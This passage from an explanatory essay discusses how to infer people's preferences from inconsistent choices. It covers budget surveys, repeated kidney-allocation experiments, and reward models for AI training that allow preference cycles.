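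Favoring the simplest explanation does not reliably rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. The explanation in which she always chooses badly needs little more than two minus signs, one for what she wants and one for how she chooses. Explanations in which she wants nothing, or wants exactly what she does and never makes a mistake, can be simpler still because they only have to describe her actions. A realistic account has to describe her values and her biases separately, so it tends to be longer.

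These results concern complexity in any "reasonable" programming language, a term the researchers acknowledge has no settled definition. Still, the results give good reason to doubt that favouring simple explanations in general will lead to the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need *normative assumptions* about what counts as a preference or a mistake, which can't come from behaviour alone.

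One reply is that fairly modest assumptions may be enough. If we assume that more than half the time people choose the option they prefer, we can reject the idea that this person always chooses badly. If we assume that she types an ideal budget she likes, we can reject the idea that she has no preferences. Someone could still claim that she types the budget she hates most, but few people would take this seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves point out that people often agree about when others are being irrational, which suggests that we already share many such assumptions.

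Xing's model shows how much an assumption of this kind can achieve. In the model, the log odds of a choice equal the difference in value multiplied by the person's attention, plus a bias towards one option:

log odds = bias + attention × difference in value.

If we put no limits on the bias, any set of values fits any choices. If we assume there is no bias and that attention is never negative, the option a person chooses more often in a pair can't be the one they value less. We can then recover the order of the options, though not how far apart they are. A stable cycle, in which one person chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A 60% of the time each, would contradict these assumptions, because no order of values could produce it.

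Assumptions everyone accepts mostly settle easy cases. We can't use them to decide whether someone who fears that an extreme budget would ruin the health service has changed her priorities or overreacted. To call her choice a mistake, we need a view about which of her reasons should count, and she may reasonably disagree with that view.

### Estimating what the British public wants to spend

Researchers can estimate a population's preferences without resolving every contradiction in an individual's answers. In the 2018 survey by Barnes and colleagues, respondents saw how the British government divided its spending among fifteen areas, based on the summaries it sends to taxpayers. They then answered five questions, each comparing the existing budget with a random proposal, and did not have to state an ideal budget.

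Every proposal changed spending in three areas, and two-thirds also changed the total amount of tax. The changes always balanced, so the deficit stayed the same. Respondents could choose the current budget, choose the proposal, or say they weren't sure.

Barnes and colleagues argue that surveys often create apparent contradictions by leaving out the budget constraint. Most people would like both higher spending and lower taxes if they could have them, so a person who asks for each in separate questions isn't necessarily confused. Someone who thinks the government wastes money can even believe both are possible.

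The researchers assumed that each person has a preferred amount for every area and that dissatisfaction grows with the square of the gap between the preferred and budgeted amounts. Each person's five answers were far too few to estimate their preferred amounts, so the researchers estimated how those amounts vary across the population. On average, people wanted 15% more for health, 13% more for pensions and 11% more for education, but 55% less for overseas aid and 58% less for the EU budget. According to Barnes and colleagues' summary, people would accept a 7% tax increase to pay for the whole package.

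When the researchers let each area have its own weight in the distance formula, the fitted weights were almost inversely proportional to current spending. This falls between measuring gaps in pounds and measuring them in percentages, although the researchers take it to mean that people think in percentages. If one area gets ten times as much as another, the same gap in pounds counts a tenth as much in the larger area, whereas it would count a hundredth as much if people thought purely in percentages. KL divergence treats small gaps similarly, since it roughly divides each squared gap by the ideal amount, and it was one of the better formulas in the Israeli polls.

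The model has no separate term for careless answers, so it can fit them only by making the population's preferred budgets more varied. It also has no term for a general reluctance to change, although respondents chose the current budget nearly twice as often as the proposals.

Barnes and colleagues therefore tested the model on a new question. They combined the average preferred amounts into one proposal and asked a new sample to compare it with the current budget. The model predicted that 73% would support the proposal, and 58% did, after an adjustment for people who weren't sure. The researchers had said in advance that they would count such a result as a "moderate success".

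They had also listed reasons why support might be lower than predicted. People might favour the status quo or object to a tax rise larger than any in the original survey, and because the proposal changed thirteen areas at once, nearly everyone would find something to dislike. The model did better at predicting which groups would be most supportive. It therefore seems a more reliable guide to people's relative priorities than to how much change they would accept.

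### When people change their minds about who gets a kidney

Sometimes the aim is to build a system that decides as a particular person would. Boerstler and colleagues (2024) studied this by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeating some of the questions on different days. Across two small studies, participants changed their answers to controversial cases about 10% to 18% of the time, and more often when the decision was difficult and when they took longer to decide.

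Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version in *Moral Change or Noise?*. They described each patient by eight features, including years of life gained, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions, and the results cover only those 404.

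On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the question. If someone does this 10% of the time, two of their answers to the same question will differ 18% of the time. Participants were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. They were less consistent when the features were evenly split, and when participants seemed to be weighing many features at once.

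The researchers then trained models to predict each person's other choices. One combined Bradley–Terry with a neural network, which learns a scoring formula from examples. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable group. A language model trained on everyone's answers had a gap of only 5 points, but it made more errors for every group.

Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a model that always predicts the same answer to a question can't be right every time if the person's answer changes. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and treated disagreement between these models as a sign that people's decision process had changed. But models fitted to 60 noisy answers each will differ between sessions even if the person's values stay the same.

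The growth in prediction errors is better evidence that people's preferences really changed. For the least stable participants, models trained on one session became less accurate over later questions in three of the four cases tested. Random slips at a constant rate would make the predictions poor from the start but wouldn't make them steadily worse. However, increasing tiredness could also explain the decline.

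Some participants came to rely on fewer features over time. They might have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case a system should follow their later answers. They might also have got tired and taken shortcuts, in which case their earlier answers may be a better guide. The choices don't show which explanation is right, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons.

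### Models that allow cycles

Researchers who train AI systems increasingly use models that can represent preference cycles. Their papers often cite human intransitivity as the reason, but most of the evidence comes from choices pooled across people. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), for example, gives two separate reasons why the Bradley–Terry model can fail: one person may use different criteria for different pairs, and different people may have different preferences.

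If half of a group ranks the options A > B > C and the other half ranks them C > B > A, each option wins half the time in every pair. The same percentages would appear if everyone were indifferent. Pooled pairwise choices can't distinguish the divided group from the indifferent one, but a ranking of all three options from each person would.

Pooling different people's comparisons can also create cycles, as with majority votes on budgets. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) assumes that every person has a consistent ranking and that all rankings are equally likely. The chance that the group's majority preferences contain a cycle then approaches 100% as the number of options grows. With three options and a very large group, it is about 9%. Since each person's ranking is consistent, these cycles come entirely from combining the rankings.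 Real groups often agree much more than this model assumes.

Xing found a cyclic pattern too large to be sampling noise in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI systems. These votes are also pooled from many people who asked different questions, so the pattern could arise if one system is better at coding, another at writing and a third at giving advice. The pattern is a good reason to doubt that a single score fully describes each system, but it isn't evidence that any voter was inconsistent.

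AI systems now often make the comparisons. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested three as judges of long answers and found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Each rate is for a single judge, so differences between people can't explain the cycles. But all three are older systems, and we can infer little about human preferences from their mistakes.

One of the newer models keeps the Bradley–Terry scores and adds a separate part for cycles. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, calculate the log odds of choosing A over B as

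(r_A − r_B) + cyclic part.

The simplest cyclic part places each option on a circle. An option has an advantage over those less than half a turn ahead of it and a disadvantage against those less than half a turn behind. If we space A, B and C evenly and give them equal scores, each has the same advantage over the next. If that advantage has the right strength, it reproduces the 60% cycle exactly.

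The scores are still necessary. Three options that form a cycle must be spread around the whole circle, so a fourth option can't be less than half a turn behind all of them and can't beat all three unless it also has a higher score. Such cases arise naturally with budgets, because someone whose choices among three budgets form a cycle may still prefer her ideal budget to each of them. An earlier design, the *General Preference Model*, uses only the cyclic part. It can represent some of these cases with more than one circle, but Huang and colleagues prove that no fixed number of circles is enough for every cycle.

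The test used sets of four answers in which one answer beat the other three, and those three formed a cycle. The combined model learned these patterns faster than the General Preference Model and ended up more accurate. But the researchers had constructed the cycles from ratings of the answers' different qualities, so while the test shows that the model can learn cycles, it doesn't show that people have cyclic preferences.

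They also compared the models on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. These are the average scores when the researchers built the models on two different language models:

| Model | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General Preference Model (best version) | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| Scores plus a cyclic part (best version) | 57.6% | 71.0% |

The combined model beat the best alternative by only 1.2 points with Gemma and 0.9 points with Llama. Small changes to its design could matter almost as much. Removing a constraint meant to make the cyclic part work properly raised one version's score by 0.6 points.

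Huang and colleagues emphasise the model's results on questions with several equally good answers. With Llama, it scored 74.5% on these, compared with 73.5% for both alternatives. These percentages are consistent with a set of 102 questions, which would make the difference one question.

RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a model can pick the best of four answers, and it doesn't contain repeated cycles from individual people. The cyclic part may have helped simply by making the model more flexible. The cyclic part also picked up some of the ordinary ranking that the scores were supposed to capture.

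In a convincing test for budgets, researchers would ask the same people about the same groups of three budgets many times, on different days. They could fit the Bradley–Terry model and the model with a cyclic part to some of each person's answers and see which better predicts the rest. If the person really follows a cyclical rule, the model with a cyclic part should predict their later choices better. If a cycle came from a slip, the Bradley–Terry model should do at least as well, because the slip probably wouldn't happen again.
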